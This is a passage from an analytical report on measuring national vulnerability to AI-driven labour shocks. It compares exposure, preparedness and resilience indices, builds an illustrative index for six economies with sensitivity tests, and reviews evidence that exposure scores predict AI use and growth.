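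AI could just as well increase those payments, since American technology companies are among the largest taxpayers. The figure measures Ireland's exposure and does not forecast a loss. But neither the AIPI, on which Ireland scores 0.69, nor Briguglio and Moncada's resilience index measures how many companies a government's revenue depends on.

### Which workers could find other jobs

A government needs to spend less on displaced workers if they can find other jobs by themselves. Manning and Aguirre scored 356 occupations, which cover 95.9% of American workers, on how well people in them could cope with losing their jobs. The score averages four things:

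- savings, without homes, cars or businesses and after unsecured debts;
- how similar the job's skills are to those used in other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones;
- the density of jobs in the places where these workers live;
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

The scores rank occupations, so a score of 75 means that the typical worker in that occupation is better placed than 75% of American workers. Some occupations with similar exposure have very different scores.

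| Occupation | Exposure to AI | Ability to adapt (0–100) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |

Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with an above-average ability to adapt, mainly because they have larger savings. Another 6.1 million are in the least adaptable quarter, though the summary by Agrawal and colleagues puts that number at 7.2 million. These least adaptable workers are most common in college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices employ many clerks.

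Some recent evidence makes the 26.5 million look less secure. The score treats older age as a handicap but not youth, yet *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is now 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as employment of the same age group in less exposed jobs. It finds no comparable gap for experienced workers. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) finds that the rates at which people find or switch jobs have fallen more among workers with high exposure to AI and high use of it, which matters because transferable skills help only if other employers are hiring.

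Manning and Aguirre accept that their score could fail if AI changed the whole economy, because the score relies on studies of workers who lost jobs while most of the labour market carried on as before. If AI made the same skills redundant in many occupations at once, workers would gain little from being able to move between those occupations.

Applying this method separately in other countries would not allow comparisons between them. Ranking workers within each country always puts the typical worker near 50, so Denmark and Burundi would have the same average. An international version would have to use common units, such as the number of months of spending a worker's savings would cover.

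It would also need data that many countries lack. Manning and Aguirre drew on seven sources, including a survey that links savings to occupation and the O\*NET records of skills. They left out any occupation with fewer than 15 people in the savings survey. Malta's labour force survey, which Gade used, had about 10,000 responses. That is an average of 28 for each of 356 occupations, so many of the smaller ones would fall below the limit. Using the 40 broad groups in the international statistics would solve that problem but put lawyers back in the same category as musicians.

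Some components would need to change as well. In poorer countries, relatives, a plot of land or a second informal job may matter more than a bank balance. A small island may have only one labour market, so its workers' ability to adapt could depend on whether they can work abroad. A Maltese accountant can look for a job anywhere in the European Union, while a Maldivian accountant has no such right.

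### Does preparedness add anything to income?

Rich countries have better internet, more graduates and stronger institutions, so a preparedness score might measure little more than income per person. *Beyond headcount and human capital* (2026) cites research in which AI readiness indices correlate so closely with wealth and the quality of government that they may not add any information beyond income.

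Garg and colleagues' Global Automation Atlas offers a partial test. The share of a country's exposed tasks for which AI is essential has a correlation of 0.90 with the AIPI, which falls to 0.42 after adjusting for GDP. The same adjustment lowers the correlation with the AIPI's regulation part from 0.84 to 0.32, and with its innovation part from 0.75 to 0.07. Income thus accounts for most of the agreement, and for nearly all of it in the innovation part. The remaining 0.42 may also be too high, because a country's reputation may have influenced how the language model labelled its tasks.

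Still, some countries with similar incomes get very different scores. Estonia and Saudi Arabia both have a GDP per person of about $30,000, but Estonia scores 0.76 and Saudi Arabia 0.58. They score the same on human capital. Estonia's lead comes from regulation (0.22 against 0.14), digital infrastructure (0.20 against 0.14) and innovation (0.16 against 0.12). Each part has a maximum of 0.25.

In *Beyond the AI Divide*, written for the World Bank, Mandon (2025) looked for countries that are more ready for AI than the sophistication of their exports and research would predict. He found 24 that also scored above the average and median for their income group, including Singapore, India, Ghana and Rwanda. Rwanda was the only low-income country among them. Regulation contributed most to the 24 countries' lead. Mandon concludes that readiness is a policy choice and advises poorer countries to start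 with governance, because a privacy law and a small AI office are cheap.

The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. Any trend line leaves many countries above it, and part of the gap will be luck or measurement error. Measurement error is especially likely in the regulation part of the score, because both of its indicators come from opinion surveys. Mandon also tested 67 historical, political and economic factors and found that life expectancy, higher education and the size of the economy in 1960 were among the best predictors of preparedness in 2023. A government can pass a privacy law within a year, but much of its score depends on conditions built up over decades.

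The IMF forecast multiplies preparedness by exposure, and both rise with income, so rich countries benefit twice. The gap between rich and poor countries widens in the forecast largely because of this formula, and would be smaller if exposure also brought losses.

### Does safe water matter for an AI shock?

Briguglio and Moncada's Multidimensional Resilience Index comes closer to measuring the ability to bear losses, because it includes public debt and the balance of payments. But they designed it for all kinds of shocks, and drinking water and sanitation make up a quarter of the index.

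Some parts of the index are useful for an AI shock. Schooling helps people change occupations, and business freedom makes it easier for new employers to start. The rule of law matters to investors and to anyone enforcing a contract with a foreign supplier. Together with debt and the current account, these indicators make up 62.5% of the index, and the other 37.5% is water, sanitation and life expectancy.

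Briguglio and Moncada include water and sanitation as signs of good environmental policy. Arguably, a state that can run a water system can probably run a benefits office too. These measures may therefore be useful in poor countries, where a government that still has to build sewers also has less money for retraining. They are much less useful for comparing rich countries, where most office work is done and nearly everyone has safe water.

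Briguglio and Moncada call a country resilient if it scores above 0.5. By the published weights, a country with top marks for water, sanitation and life expectancy needs only 0.2 on everything else to reach that line (0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2), so it could be deep in debt, poorly schooled and hostile to new businesses. Going from the lowest public debt in the world to the highest would lower a country's score by 0.0625 points, half as much as going from the safest drinking water to the most dangerous. For a government that has to support 100,000 displaced clerks, debt would matter far more than drinking water.

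## Building a vulnerability index for AI shocks

Briguglio's Economic Vulnerability Index (EVI) measures how much a country depends on foreigners, and the national exposure score measures how much of the country's work AI can do. An index of vulnerability to AI shocks needs both kinds of information, because the exposure score doesn't account for who pays for that work. The illustrative index below combines published figures to show which design choices matter. No institution uses it, and nobody has tested it against events.

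### Adapting the EVI

| EVI indicator | Decision | Indicator in the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Trade openness | Keep | Exports plus imports relative to GDP |
| Export concentration | Replace | AI-exposed exports relative to GDP |
| Imported food and fuel | Replace | Dependence on foreign AI suppliers |
| Damage from natural hazards | Drop | None |
| None | Add | National exposure score |
| None | Add | Remittances relative to GDP |

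Trade openness stays in the index because AI could cause a recession in a country's export markets, which would hurt exporters of furniture as well as call centres. It is a crude measure, for the reasons Arvis and colleagues give. Their estimate of income from foreign buyers would be better, but the ordinary ratio is available for 161 countries.

The index replaces export concentration with E, the share of GDP that a country earns from exports AI could affect. A country that depends on copper has concentrated exports, but a chatbot could do little of the work of producing them. Some of the data needed to calculate E exists. Kadir used figures from the UN trade body UNCTAD to study exports of digitally deliverable services, such as software and finance, in 151 countries. Garg and colleagues publish exposure measures by country and industry, which could supply the share of each export that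 AI could affect. The share of export sales that stays in each country as income would need separate estimates.

Kadir also found that exports of these services are higher in countries that are more ready for AI, so countries with a high score for E will often be able to adapt.

The index measures dependence on AI suppliers instead of dependence on food and fuel imports, though there is a case for including both. A country that loses its call centres still has to pay for imported oil, but without the foreign currency the call centres used to earn. The index leaves out natural hazards because AI doesn't change how often events such as typhoons occur.

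The index uses the national exposure score to represent the domestic labour shock. This is an imperfect measure because it counts jobs AI would improve along with jobs AI would replace. A count of jobs with high exposure and low complementarity would work better, but the IMF's figures are for groups of countries, not individual ones.

The EVI does not include remittances. Uzbekistan, which has the lowest EVI of 177 countries, received remittances worth 14.4% of its GDP in 2025.

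Resilience remains a separate score, measured by Briguglio and Moncada's Multidimensional Resilience Index (MRI). Averaging it with vulnerability would let good government offset dependence on foreign customers, and readers could not tell from the total which of the two a country had.

### Scores for six economies

Luxembourg, Malta, the Philippines, India, Tajikistan and Burundi cover a wide range of incomes and sources of foreign earnings. Only three of the five indicators have comparable figures for nearly all of them. *Trade openness* ranks countries by trade relative to GDP in 2023, and LumiStats' *Remittances Received by Country* covers 2025. Both use World Bank data. National exposure scores come from Murugan and colleagues.

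The illustrative index uses the UN panel's rule for outliers because, with plain min-max rescaling, extreme values would push nearly every other country's score towards 0. Luxembourg's trade is worth 404% of its GDP, and Tajikistan's remittances are worth 58%. The Philippines receives four times as much in remittances, relative to GDP, as the median country, yet it would score only 0.15 on that indicator.

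Trade is between about 56% and 114% of GDP in the middle half of countries. Adding one and a half times that spread to 114% gives a limit of about 202%. The six economies above it, including Luxembourg and Malta, all score 1. The United Arab Emirates is just inside the limit, and its value of 202.33% is the top of the scale for the rest. For remittances, the limit is about 15%, and Uzbekistan has the highest value within it.

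The Philippines' three scores are:

trade = (67.42 − 2.47) / (202.33 − 2.47) = 0.325

exposure = (0.252 − 0.144) / (0.37 − 0.144) = 0.478

remittances = (8.5 − 0.015) / (14.4 − 0.015) = 0.590

In these formulas, Sudan has the lowest value for trade, Burundi for exposure and Kuwait for remittances. The table lists each raw value with its score in brackets.

| Economy | Trade, % of GDP | National exposure | Remittances, % of GDP | Average |
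|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 404.46 (1) | 0.37 (1) | 2.7 (0.187) | 2.187 / 3 = 0.729 |
| Malta | 232.47 (1) | Missing (0.748 assumed) | 0.1 (0.006) | 1.754 / 3 = 0.585 |
| Tajikistan | 65.63 (0.316) | 0.222 (0.345) | 57.7 (1) | 1.661 / 3 = 0.554 |
| Philippines | 67.42 (0.325) | 0.252 (0.478) | 8.5 (0.590) | 1.393 / 3 = 0.464 |
| India | 44.99 (0.213) | 0.217 (0.323) | 3.8 (0.263) | 0.799 / 3 = 0.266 |
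| Burundi | 29.74 (0.136) | 0.144 (0) | 8.1 (0.562) | 0.698 / 3 = 0.233 |

LumiStats has no remittance figure for Malta, so the 0.1% comes from an older World Bank figure in *List of countries by remittances received*. Murugan and colleagues have no exposure score for Malta either, so the table uses Italy's, 0.313. Without an exposure score, Malta's average could be anywhere from 0.335 to 0.669, and it passes 0.5 if the score is above 0.256. Romania's score is 0.272, and Gade found that Malta has about as many highly exposed jobs as other advanced economies, so Malta's high placement is fairly safe despite the missing score.

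The next table adds resilience and divides both axes at 0.5, as Briguglio and Moncada do.

| Economy | Vulnerability | Resilience (MRI) | Category | Category with the original EVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 0.729 | 0.934 | Self-made | Self-made |
| Malta | 0.585 | 0.816 | Self-made | Self-made |
| Tajikistan | 0.554 | 0.232 | Worst-case | Worst-case |
| Philippines | 0.464 | 0.368 | Prodigal-son | Worst-case |
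| India | 0.266 | 0.362 | Prodigal-son | Prodigal-son |
| Burundi | 0.233 | 0.115 | Prodigal-son | Prodigal-son |

All six countries are far from the resilience threshold. On vulnerability, only the Philippines changes category. The index designed for AI unexpectedly rates it as less vulnerable than the EVI does, although its call centres are the standard example of an industry that AI threatens. This is because the index does not yet include an indicator for call centres.

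### What the missing indicators would change

Estimates of E are available for two of the six economies. For the Philippines, E is 7.0% of GDP if AI could affect every outsourcing contract. Under the same assumptions, E for India is 203.7 × 0.85 / 4,000 = 4.3% of GDP, based on software services exports of $203.7 billion and a GDP of roughly $4 trillion. Without figures for other countries, we can't tell where these two values fall between the lowest and highest. We can still calculate the E score each economy would need for its average over four indicators to reach 0.5.

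| Economy | Score on E needed for an average of 0.5 | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | Already there | Stays high |
| Malta | 0.246 | Unclear |
| Tajikistan | 0.339 | Falls below 0.5 |
| Philippines | 0.607 | Probably rises above 0.5 |
| India | 1.201 (impossible) | Stays low |
| Burundi | 1.302 (impossible) | Stays low |

The Philippines would reach 0.607 if the scale's maximum were 11.5% of GDP or less (7.0 / 0.607). That seems likely, because the outlier rule would keep a few financial centres from raising the maximum too far. If AI could affect only half of the contracts, the maximum would have to be below 5.8%, which is less likely.

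Tajikistan exports little office work and would score close to 0 on E, so its average would fall to about 0.415 even though the country would be no safer. Each unrelated indicator added to the index lowers the average of a country with one severe dependence. The UN panel's method, which averages the squares of the scores, limits this effect and would leave Tajikistan at 0.55.

Supplier dependence is harder to measure. *Measurement of Digital Dependence*, from CASSIS, a research centre at the University of Bonn, describes a Digital Dependence Index that uses 23 indicators to score countries from 0 to 1, with those above 0.5 counted as more dependent. But the index covers digital technology in general, so it can't show whether a country's banks would stop working without a particular AI model. The 2026 European Digital Resilience Index has the same limitation. According to Solutions Magazine's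 *Belgium ranks 23rd out of 27*, it found that the main government websites of Malta, Ireland, Belgium, Lithuania and the Netherlands depend heavily on American infrastructure.

Even so, an indicator of supplier dependence would probably look much like the exposure column. All six economies get their most capable AI from abroad, so their dependence varies mainly with how much they use it, and Murugan and colleagues find that countries with higher exposure scores use AI more. Counting exposure twice therefore gives a rough idea of how adding the indicator would change the index.

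### Changing the weights

The first column of results repeats the equal-weight averages. In each of the next three columns, one indicator has half the weight and the other two have a quarter each.

| Economy | Equal weights | Trade counts double | Exposure counts double | Remittances count double | Exposure left out | No outlier rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 0.729 | 0.797 | 0.797 | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.682 |
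| Malta | 0.585 | 0.688 | 0.625 | 0.440 | 0.503 | 0.440 |
| Tajikistan | 0.554 | 0.494 | 0.502 | 0.665 | 0.658 | 0.501 |
| Philippines | 0.464 | 0.429 | 0.468 | 0.496 | 0.457 | 0.262 |
| India | 0.266 | 0.253 | 0.280 | 0.266 | 0.238 | 0.165 |
| Burundi | 0.233 | 0.209 | 0.175 | 0.315 | 0.349 | 0.069 |

Luxembourg stays above 0.5 in every column, and India and Burundi stay well below it. Whether Malta and Tajikistan score above 0.5 depends on the weight given to a single indicator. Malta falls below 0.5 if remittances, of which it has almost none, count double, and Tajikistan falls just below if trade counts double. The Philippines stays below 0.5 throughout, but its score of 0.496 in one column is too close for the category to mean much.

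The outlier rule matters about as much as the weights. Without it, Malta's trade score falls from 1 to 0.572, because Luxembourg's trade sets the top of the scale. Luxembourg's figure was 404% in 2023, but UNCTAD's *Economy, investment and finance* gives 362% for 2025, with Hong Kong now highest at 399%. A plain min-max score for Malta would therefore change from year to year with the business of Luxembourg's banks and Hong Kong's ports.

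Adjusting trade for goods that merely pass through a country could also change Malta's result. If only half of recorded trade in Luxembourg and Malta reflected real reliance on foreigners, Luxembourg's score would still be about 1, but Malta's would fall to 0.569 and its average to 0.441. Such adjustments tend to be largest for small trading centres.

### Multiplying instead of averaging

Pirrone and colleagues multiplied the strengths of AI developers' inputs instead of averaging their scores. Applied to countries, with t, e and r for the scores on trade, exposure and remittances, their formula is:

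V = 1 − [(1 − t) × (1 − e) × (1 − r)]^(1/3)

For the Philippines, this gives 1 − (0.675 × 0.522 × 0.410)^(1/3) = 0.475. Taking the geometric mean of the scores themselves, (t × e × r)^(1/3), gives 0.451 instead.

| Economy | Average | Multiplying strengths | Multiplying scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 0.729 | 1 | 0.571 |
| Malta | 0.585 | 1 | 0.164 |
| Tajikistan | 0.554 | 1 | 0.478 |
| Philippines | 0.464 | 0.475 | 0.451 |
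| India | 0.266 | 0.268 | 0.262 |
| Burundi | 0.233 | 0.277 | 0 |

The two products give opposite results for Malta and very different ones for Tajikistan. Multiplying strengths gives the maximum to any country with one extreme dependence, while multiplying scores gives a high result only to countries that are dependent in every way. Malta's lack of remittances therefore brings its product of scores close to zero, despite its vulnerability through trade.

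Multiplying scores is clearly wrong, since a country can be ruined through one channel alone. Multiplying strengths allows for that, but the data don't support it. In the O-ring theory that Pirrone and colleagues borrowed, a score of 1 means that an essential part has failed. On the illustrative index, it means only that a country trades or receives more than most. At least 19 countries, including Singapore, Nepal and Jamaica, would tie at 1. The average is the least bad of the three methods, though it understates the risk to Tajikistan.

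### Countries and sectors each approach flags

The table sets the occupational ranking beside the two vulnerability indices. The United States is included for contrast.

| Economy | National exposure | Original EVI | Illustrative index | Work that accounts for its exposure | Foreign income most at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 0.37 | 0.864 | 0.729 | Business and administration (39%); law, social and cultural work (10%) | Financial services |
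| Malta | Missing | 0.797 | 0.585 | Business administration, sales, clerical work | Exports in general |
| Tajikistan | 0.222 | 0.756 | 0.554 | No breakdown published | Migrants' wages, mostly from Russia |
| Philippines | 0.252 | 0.531 | 0.464 | Sales, clerical and professional work | Outsourcing; migrants' wages |
| India | 0.217 | 0.321 | 0.266 | Office work (14% of jobs, 30% of wages) | Software and outsourcing |
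| Burundi | 0.144 | 0.382 | 0.233 | Subsistence farming, fishing and gathering (69%) | Migrants' wages |
| United States | 0.323 | 0.052 | 0.302 | Office work (61% of jobs) | Little relative to GDP |

The occupational ranking and the EVI differ most for the United States, which is near the top of the ranking but has the second-lowest EVI in the world. Americans do a great deal of office work, mostly for one another. If AI replaced some of it, the savings would go largely to American firms and the fees to American AI companies. Clerks in Ohio could still lose their jobs, but a vulnerability index measures losses to the country as a whole, so it is a poor guide to how those clerks would fare.

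Tajikistan is the reverse case, with a below-average exposure score and a high score on both vulnerability indices. Its original EVI score is high because of trade, imports and disasters, while its score on the illustrative index is high because of remittances, which had risen to 57.7% of GDP by 2025. The remittance score would stay at 1 even if AI threatened only a quarter of this money, or 14.4% of GDP. This matters because many Tajik migrants are builders, so the share at risk may be small.

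Honduras and El Salvador are similar to Tajikistan. Remittances are worth about a quarter of GDP or more in both, and Murugan and colleagues note that over 80% of the money comes from the United States, where office work is far more common. Both countries score about 0.62 on the illustrative index, although neither has an above-average exposure score. Uzbekistan, which has the lowest EVI in the world, has no exposure score, but one of only 0.185 would put it above 0.5, in the vulnerable half of the index. Its neighbours Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan have exposure scores of 0.240 and 0.222.

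Estimates of the Philippines' vulnerability depend on the measure used. Quach and Huang cite an ILO estimate that 28.1% of Philippine workers are exposed to generative AI, more than the South-East Asian average of 22.9% but well below Singapore's 42.2%. This estimate does not account for foreign currency. The consultancy Capital Economics ranks the Philippines 43rd of 47 countries, with a score of 21 out of 100, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines ranks near bottom globally in AI readiness* (2026). That index measures the ability to profit from AI, so it does not directly measure losses or account for how much income is at stake. On the illustrative index, the country is moderately vulnerable without E and probably highly vulnerable with it.

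India ranks low mostly because its economy is so large. Its software exports are about five times the Philippines' outsourcing revenue, but its GDP is about eight times the Philippines'. No score on the missing export indicator would lift India above 0.5. A low score is reasonable for the country as a whole but misleading for Bangalore, whose economy depends far more on software. An index for a large country would have to score its states or cities separately.

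Most of Burundi's vulnerability score comes from remittances, which equal 8.1% of GDP. The index scores them the same way as remittances to the Philippines, although the two countries' migrants may live in very different places. Multiplying remittances by the host countries' exposure to AI, as Murugan and colleagues do, would account for this.

Luxembourg is at the top of both rankings. Finance accounts for much of its office work and trade, so the index partly counts the same industry twice.

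Correcting the exposure scores for what workers do in each country, as Lewandowski and colleagues did, would lower the figures for India, Tajikistan and Burundi. It would affect the categories less, since none of them change even when exposure is left out.

### An index of human capital vulnerability

The closest published precedent is *Methodology for Calculating the Human Capital Vulnerability to AI Index* (2026), by Onyshchenko, Maslii and colleagues. It measures how vulnerable a country's workforce is to AI using 24 indicators in five parts: technological readiness, people's ability to adapt, the protection that institutions provide, weaknesses in the labour market, and migration. Onyshchenko and colleagues rescaled the indicators by the min-max method and weighted the five parts using principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the combination of variables that best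 captures the differences between countries.

The index was applied to six countries, chosen by sorting a larger group into clusters. Finland had low vulnerability because of its strong institutions. Ukraine's was critical because weaknesses in its economy, institutions and labour market compounded one another, and migration added to them. Germany, France, Estonia and Poland were in between, for reasons ranging from exposed jobs to migration pressures and limited technological readiness.

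The illustrative index can be calculated for the same countries. Ukraine lacks an exposure score, so it has a range.

| Country | Human capital index | Illustrative index | Resilience (MRI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Low | 0.389 | 1.000 |
| France | Intermediate | 0.401 | 0.864 |
| Germany | Intermediate | 0.424 | 0.931 |
| Poland | Intermediate | 0.455 | 0.670 |
| Estonia | Intermediate | 0.526 | 0.774 |
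| Ukraine | Critical | 0.231 to 0.565 | 0.360 |

Finland ranks safest on all three measures. Estonia is the most vulnerable of the five countries with complete data on the illustrative index, because its trade is worth 155% of GDP. Neither foreign trade nor dependence on AI suppliers is among the five parts of the human capital index. Three of those parts, readiness, adaptability and institutional protection, concern what this reference calls preparedness or resilience, so it is unsurprising that Finland and Ukraine are at opposite ends of both the human capital index and the MRI.

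The index's six-country sample makes its scores hard to interpret. Min-max rescaling gives the worst possible score on each indicator to whichever of the six does worst, and that would often be Ukraine, which is at war and much poorer than the others. Adding Burundi to the sample would probably make Ukraine look far better. Principal component analysis gives weight only to indicators that vary between countries, so if all six had equally poor unemployment insurance, it would give unemployment insurance no weight, however much it mattered to people who lost their jobs.

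### Fixed features and fast-moving AI

Briguglio and Moncada designed the EVI around features that are "permanent or quasi permanent", whereas AI capability changes within months. One could reasonably object that such an index is useless for AI shocks.

Part of the answer is to keep the two kinds of indicator separate. Trade and remittances describe the country, while the exposure score also reflects what AI can do. The first kind needs an update every year or two, and the second whenever AI improves noticeably. Even the first kind is less permanent than the theory assumes. For example, Tajikistan's remittances rose from 39% of GDP in 2023 to 57.7% in 2025.

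Min-max rescaling is a more serious obstacle. If advances in AI doubled every country's exposure score, the lowest and highest scores would double too, so the rescaled scores would stay the same and the index would not reflect the advance. Using fixed limits instead of the lowest and highest countries' scores would solve this. The exposure score already runs from 0 to 1 by definition, so it can enter the average without rescaling.

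The table does this for three cases: today's AI, AI that doubles every exposure score, and AI that could do all work.

| Economy | Today | Exposure doubles | AI could do all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 0.519 | 0.642 | 0.729 |
| Malta | 0.440 | 0.544 | 0.669 |
| Tajikistan | 0.513 | 0.587 | 0.772 |
| Philippines | 0.389 | 0.473 | 0.638 |
| India | 0.231 | 0.303 | 0.492 |
| Burundi | 0.281 | 0.329 | 0.566 |

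Every economy becomes more vulnerable as AI improves. Malta rises above 0.5 in the second case, and only India remains slightly below it in the third. Once AI can do everything, exposure is 1 in every country, and all remaining differences in vulnerability come from trade and remittances. Only the slow-moving indicators used by small-state economists would then still distinguish between countries, which is a reasonable argument against the claim that AI makes those indicators obsolete.

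The calculation's weakness is that it holds trade and remittances fixed while AI transforms the economy. If machines could do every job, few migrants would find work in Russia, and Tajikistan's remittances would fall too. The index measures how much a country has to lose when a shock begins, so its results for the third case don't describe the world afterward.

### Adding up different shocks

Similar average scores can hide different vulnerabilities. Malta averages 0.585 and Tajikistan 0.554, but their component scores are 1, 0.748 and 0.006 for Malta, and 0.316, 0.345 and 1 for Tajikistan. Malta would need to keep its foreign customers and find new jobs for office workers, while Tajikistan would need domestic jobs for returning migrants.

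A total also assumes that the shocks add up, but some, such as a hardware boom and a loss of call-centre work, can offset each other. A deep recession in rich countries, by contrast, could cut exports and remittances together, and the average would understate the harm to a country like the Philippines that relies on both.

The consultancy Whiteshield's *Global Labour Resilience Index Report 2026* (2026) ranks countries on more than 70 indicators of how well their labour markets withstand disruption. It separates slow-moving fundamentals, such as demographics and institutions, from the ability to absorb shocks and adapt to them, and it has a separate stress test for a breakdown in world trade. The overall ranking hides differences between its parts. The United States comes first overall, but China and South Korea have overtaken it on the part that concerns AI.

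A government can compare different shocks without weighting them by expressing each as a loss of national income. For example, it could calculate the losses from a 10% fall in remittances and, separately, from the disappearance of half of AI-exposed exports, both as shares of GDP.

| Economy | Remittances fall by 10% | Half of AI-exposed exports disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Tajikistan | 5.8% | Missing |
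| Philippines | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Burundi | 0.8% | Missing |
| India | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Luxembourg | 0.3% | Missing |
| Malta | 0.01% | Missing |

The sizes of the two shocks are assumptions, and a reader who disagrees with them can change them and see the effect at once, which is harder to do with an index weight of one third. On these assumptions, outsourcing is a much bigger risk to the Philippines than remittances. The illustrative index could not show this because it has no data on outsourcing. India could lose 2.2% of GDP, which would be a serious recession, yet every version of the index places it in the safer half of countries.

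The loss table is also incomplete, since it covers only the first round of damage and leaves out supplier dependence. The index is still useful for the narrower task of using existing data to sort 100 or more countries into those that need a closer look and those that probably don't. For that purpose, the three scores should appear next to the average, and any country within about 0.1 of the line, on either side, should get the closer look. Of the six economies, that means Malta, Tajikistan and the Philippines.

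## Whether the scores predict what happens

Nobody has tested the illustrative index, but researchers have tested several of its ingredients. They have compared exposure scores with AI use, growth and unemployment. The crises of 2008–09 and 2020 also show whether small, open economies lose more than others, as the vulnerability indices imply.

### Where people use AI

Exposure scores should at least predict where people use AI, because today's AI is most useful for office work. Murugan and colleagues compared their national scores with figures from three companies. Anthropic reported how much people in each country used Claude during a week in February 2026. OpenAI ranked countries by ChatGPT use per person in 2025. Microsoft estimated the share of working-age people who used any of about 20 AI services in early 2026.

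All three measures rise with the exposure score. A score 0.10 higher, roughly the gap between India and the United States, predicts about 12 times as much Claude use per person and an adoption rate 20 percentage points higher on Microsoft's measure. The table shows how much of the variation between countries each predictor explains.

| Predictor | Claude use (114 countries) | ChatGPT ranking (88 countries) | Microsoft's adoption rate (106 countries) |
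|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure score | 77% | 81% | 61% |
| White-collar share of jobs | 79% | 83% | 65% |
| National income per person | 84% | 87% | 60% |
| White-collar share and income | 86% | 91% | 67% |
| All three | 86% | 91% | 67% |

The exposure score predicts the use of Claude and ChatGPT, but income alone predicts it better. The score adds almost nothing to a prediction based on a country's income and white-collar share, as one would expect, since those two statistics explain nearly all of the variation in the score.

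AI use is also a poor test of whether exposure scores can help governments prepare for losses. Microsoft's list includes Character.ai, a companion service, so the adoption rate mixes entertainment with work. Even use at work does not show whether the worker gains from AI or AI is about to replace them.

### Predicting a country left out

Explaining existing data is easier than predicting new cases, because a researcher can adjust an equation until it fits. Garg and colleagues therefore tested their Global Automation Atlas, which rates the same tasks separately for each country, on countries they had left out of the estimation.

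Garg and colleagues checked the Atlas scores against a World Bank survey of the technology that firms use, from handwritten records to advanced machinery. For Kenya, for example, they estimated how the scores relate to the sophistication of firms' technology in the other countries, then applied that relationship to Kenya's scores. They compared the resulting prediction with what Kenyan firms had reported, and did the same for each of the other countries.

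The measure of accuracy was the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss and so gives large misses more weight. Misses of 2 and 14 points, for example, give √((4 + 196) / 2) = 10. A second test used Eurostat figures on the share of firms that use AI.

| | World Bank survey | Eurostat survey |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 12, including Kenya, India and South Korea | 23 in Europe |
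| Error without the Atlas's country-specific scores | 13.1 | 11.7 |
| Error with them | 11.4 | 10.8 |
| Countries predicted more accurately | 11 | 19 |

If the country-specific scores made no difference, each country would be like a coin toss, and 11 or more heads in 12 tosses come up only about 0.3% of the time. But the World Bank test was easy to pass. The rival forecast used the same score for an industry in every country, so it could not distinguish between Kenya and South Korea. A forecast based on income per person would probably have beaten it too. The Eurostat result is stronger evidence, because the rival forecast already included each country's score on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, and the Atlas still reduced the error by about 8%.

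The improvement comes from broad differences between countries. Once Garg and colleagues removed the averages for each country, industry and business function from the World Bank data, the scores explained less than 0.1% of the remaining variation. In the Eurostat data, the remaining correlation was negative. The Atlas can therefore help predict which countries' firms use less advanced technology, but it cannot yet identify which industries within a country are unusually far behind.

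Fitting the equation without a country also does not remove information about that country from the language model that produced the scores. The World Bank carried out its survey between 2019 and 2023, and the model's training data may include the published results or articles about them. Testing the scores against outcomes from after their publication would rule this out.

After adjusting for income, internet access and region, the Atlas's exposure measure is more closely related to the share of AI use that is for work than to the amount of use. Across countries, the adjustment reduces the measure's correlation with ChatGPT use from 0.89 to 0.16, and with Claude use from 0.63 to −0.16. After the same adjustment, its correlation with the share of use that is for work is 0.40 for ChatGPT and 0.47 for Claude.

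The Atlas's measure of how much physical manufacturing work machines could do also tracks robot use reasonably well. Across 23 European countries, it has a correlation of 0.69 with the share of manufacturers that use industrial robots. Scores based on chatbots ignore robots, which matters for countries with many factory workers, such as Bangladesh.

### Growth in exposed industries

If AI were already raising output, industries that can use it should be growing faster, especially in countries that are ready for it. Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2025), the BIS researchers whose simulation of 70 countries appeared earlier, looked for this pattern in past data. Their paper, *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, measures how much the output of 16 industries in 56 economies grew between 2022 and 2023, after inflation.

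Their equation multiplies an industry's exposure to AI by its country's score on the IMF's preparedness index. It also includes a term for each country, which absorbs anything that affected the whole economy, and one for each industry, which absorbs anything that affected that industry everywhere. The product of exposure and preparedness therefore measures whether exposed industries did especially well in well-prepared countries.

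When preparedness is one standard deviation higher, the growth gap between a highly exposed industry and a barely exposed one is about two percentage points wider. This result held when Gambacorta and colleagues accounted for the number of robots in each industry. Finance, education and information services are the most exposed industries, while agriculture, transport and construction are the least.

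AI probably did not cause a gap this large so early. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and in a survey the following April only a third of respondents said their organisations regularly used generative AI in at least one part of the business. In the IMF's cautious scenario, AI adds just 1.5% to American productivity over a decade. Adding the combination of exposure and preparedness to the equation raised the share of variation it explained from 15.7% to 16.0%, so nearly all the differences in growth had other causes.

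Banks and software companies in rich, well-governed countries may have had a good year for reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher interest rates or the recovery from the pandemic. Gambacorta and colleagues do not report a comparison with an earlier period, such as 2017 to 2018, that would help test this. If exposed industries in well-prepared countries were already growing faster before generative AI existed, AI cannot be the explanation.

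They also used American exposure scores for industries in every country. When they converted their estimates into effects on whole economies, Luxembourg had the largest estimated gain and Hong Kong the second largest, largely because both have big financial industries. That ranking follows from the equation and each economy's mix of industries, so it is not separate evidence that Luxembourg has gained from AI.

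The BIS has since reported that business investment has grown faster in economies that score higher on the preparedness index. This fits the idea that prepared countries move first on AI, but the AI boom has also brought data centres and chip orders to many of the same countries, and these raise investment whether or not local firms use AI well.

### Unemployment and hiring

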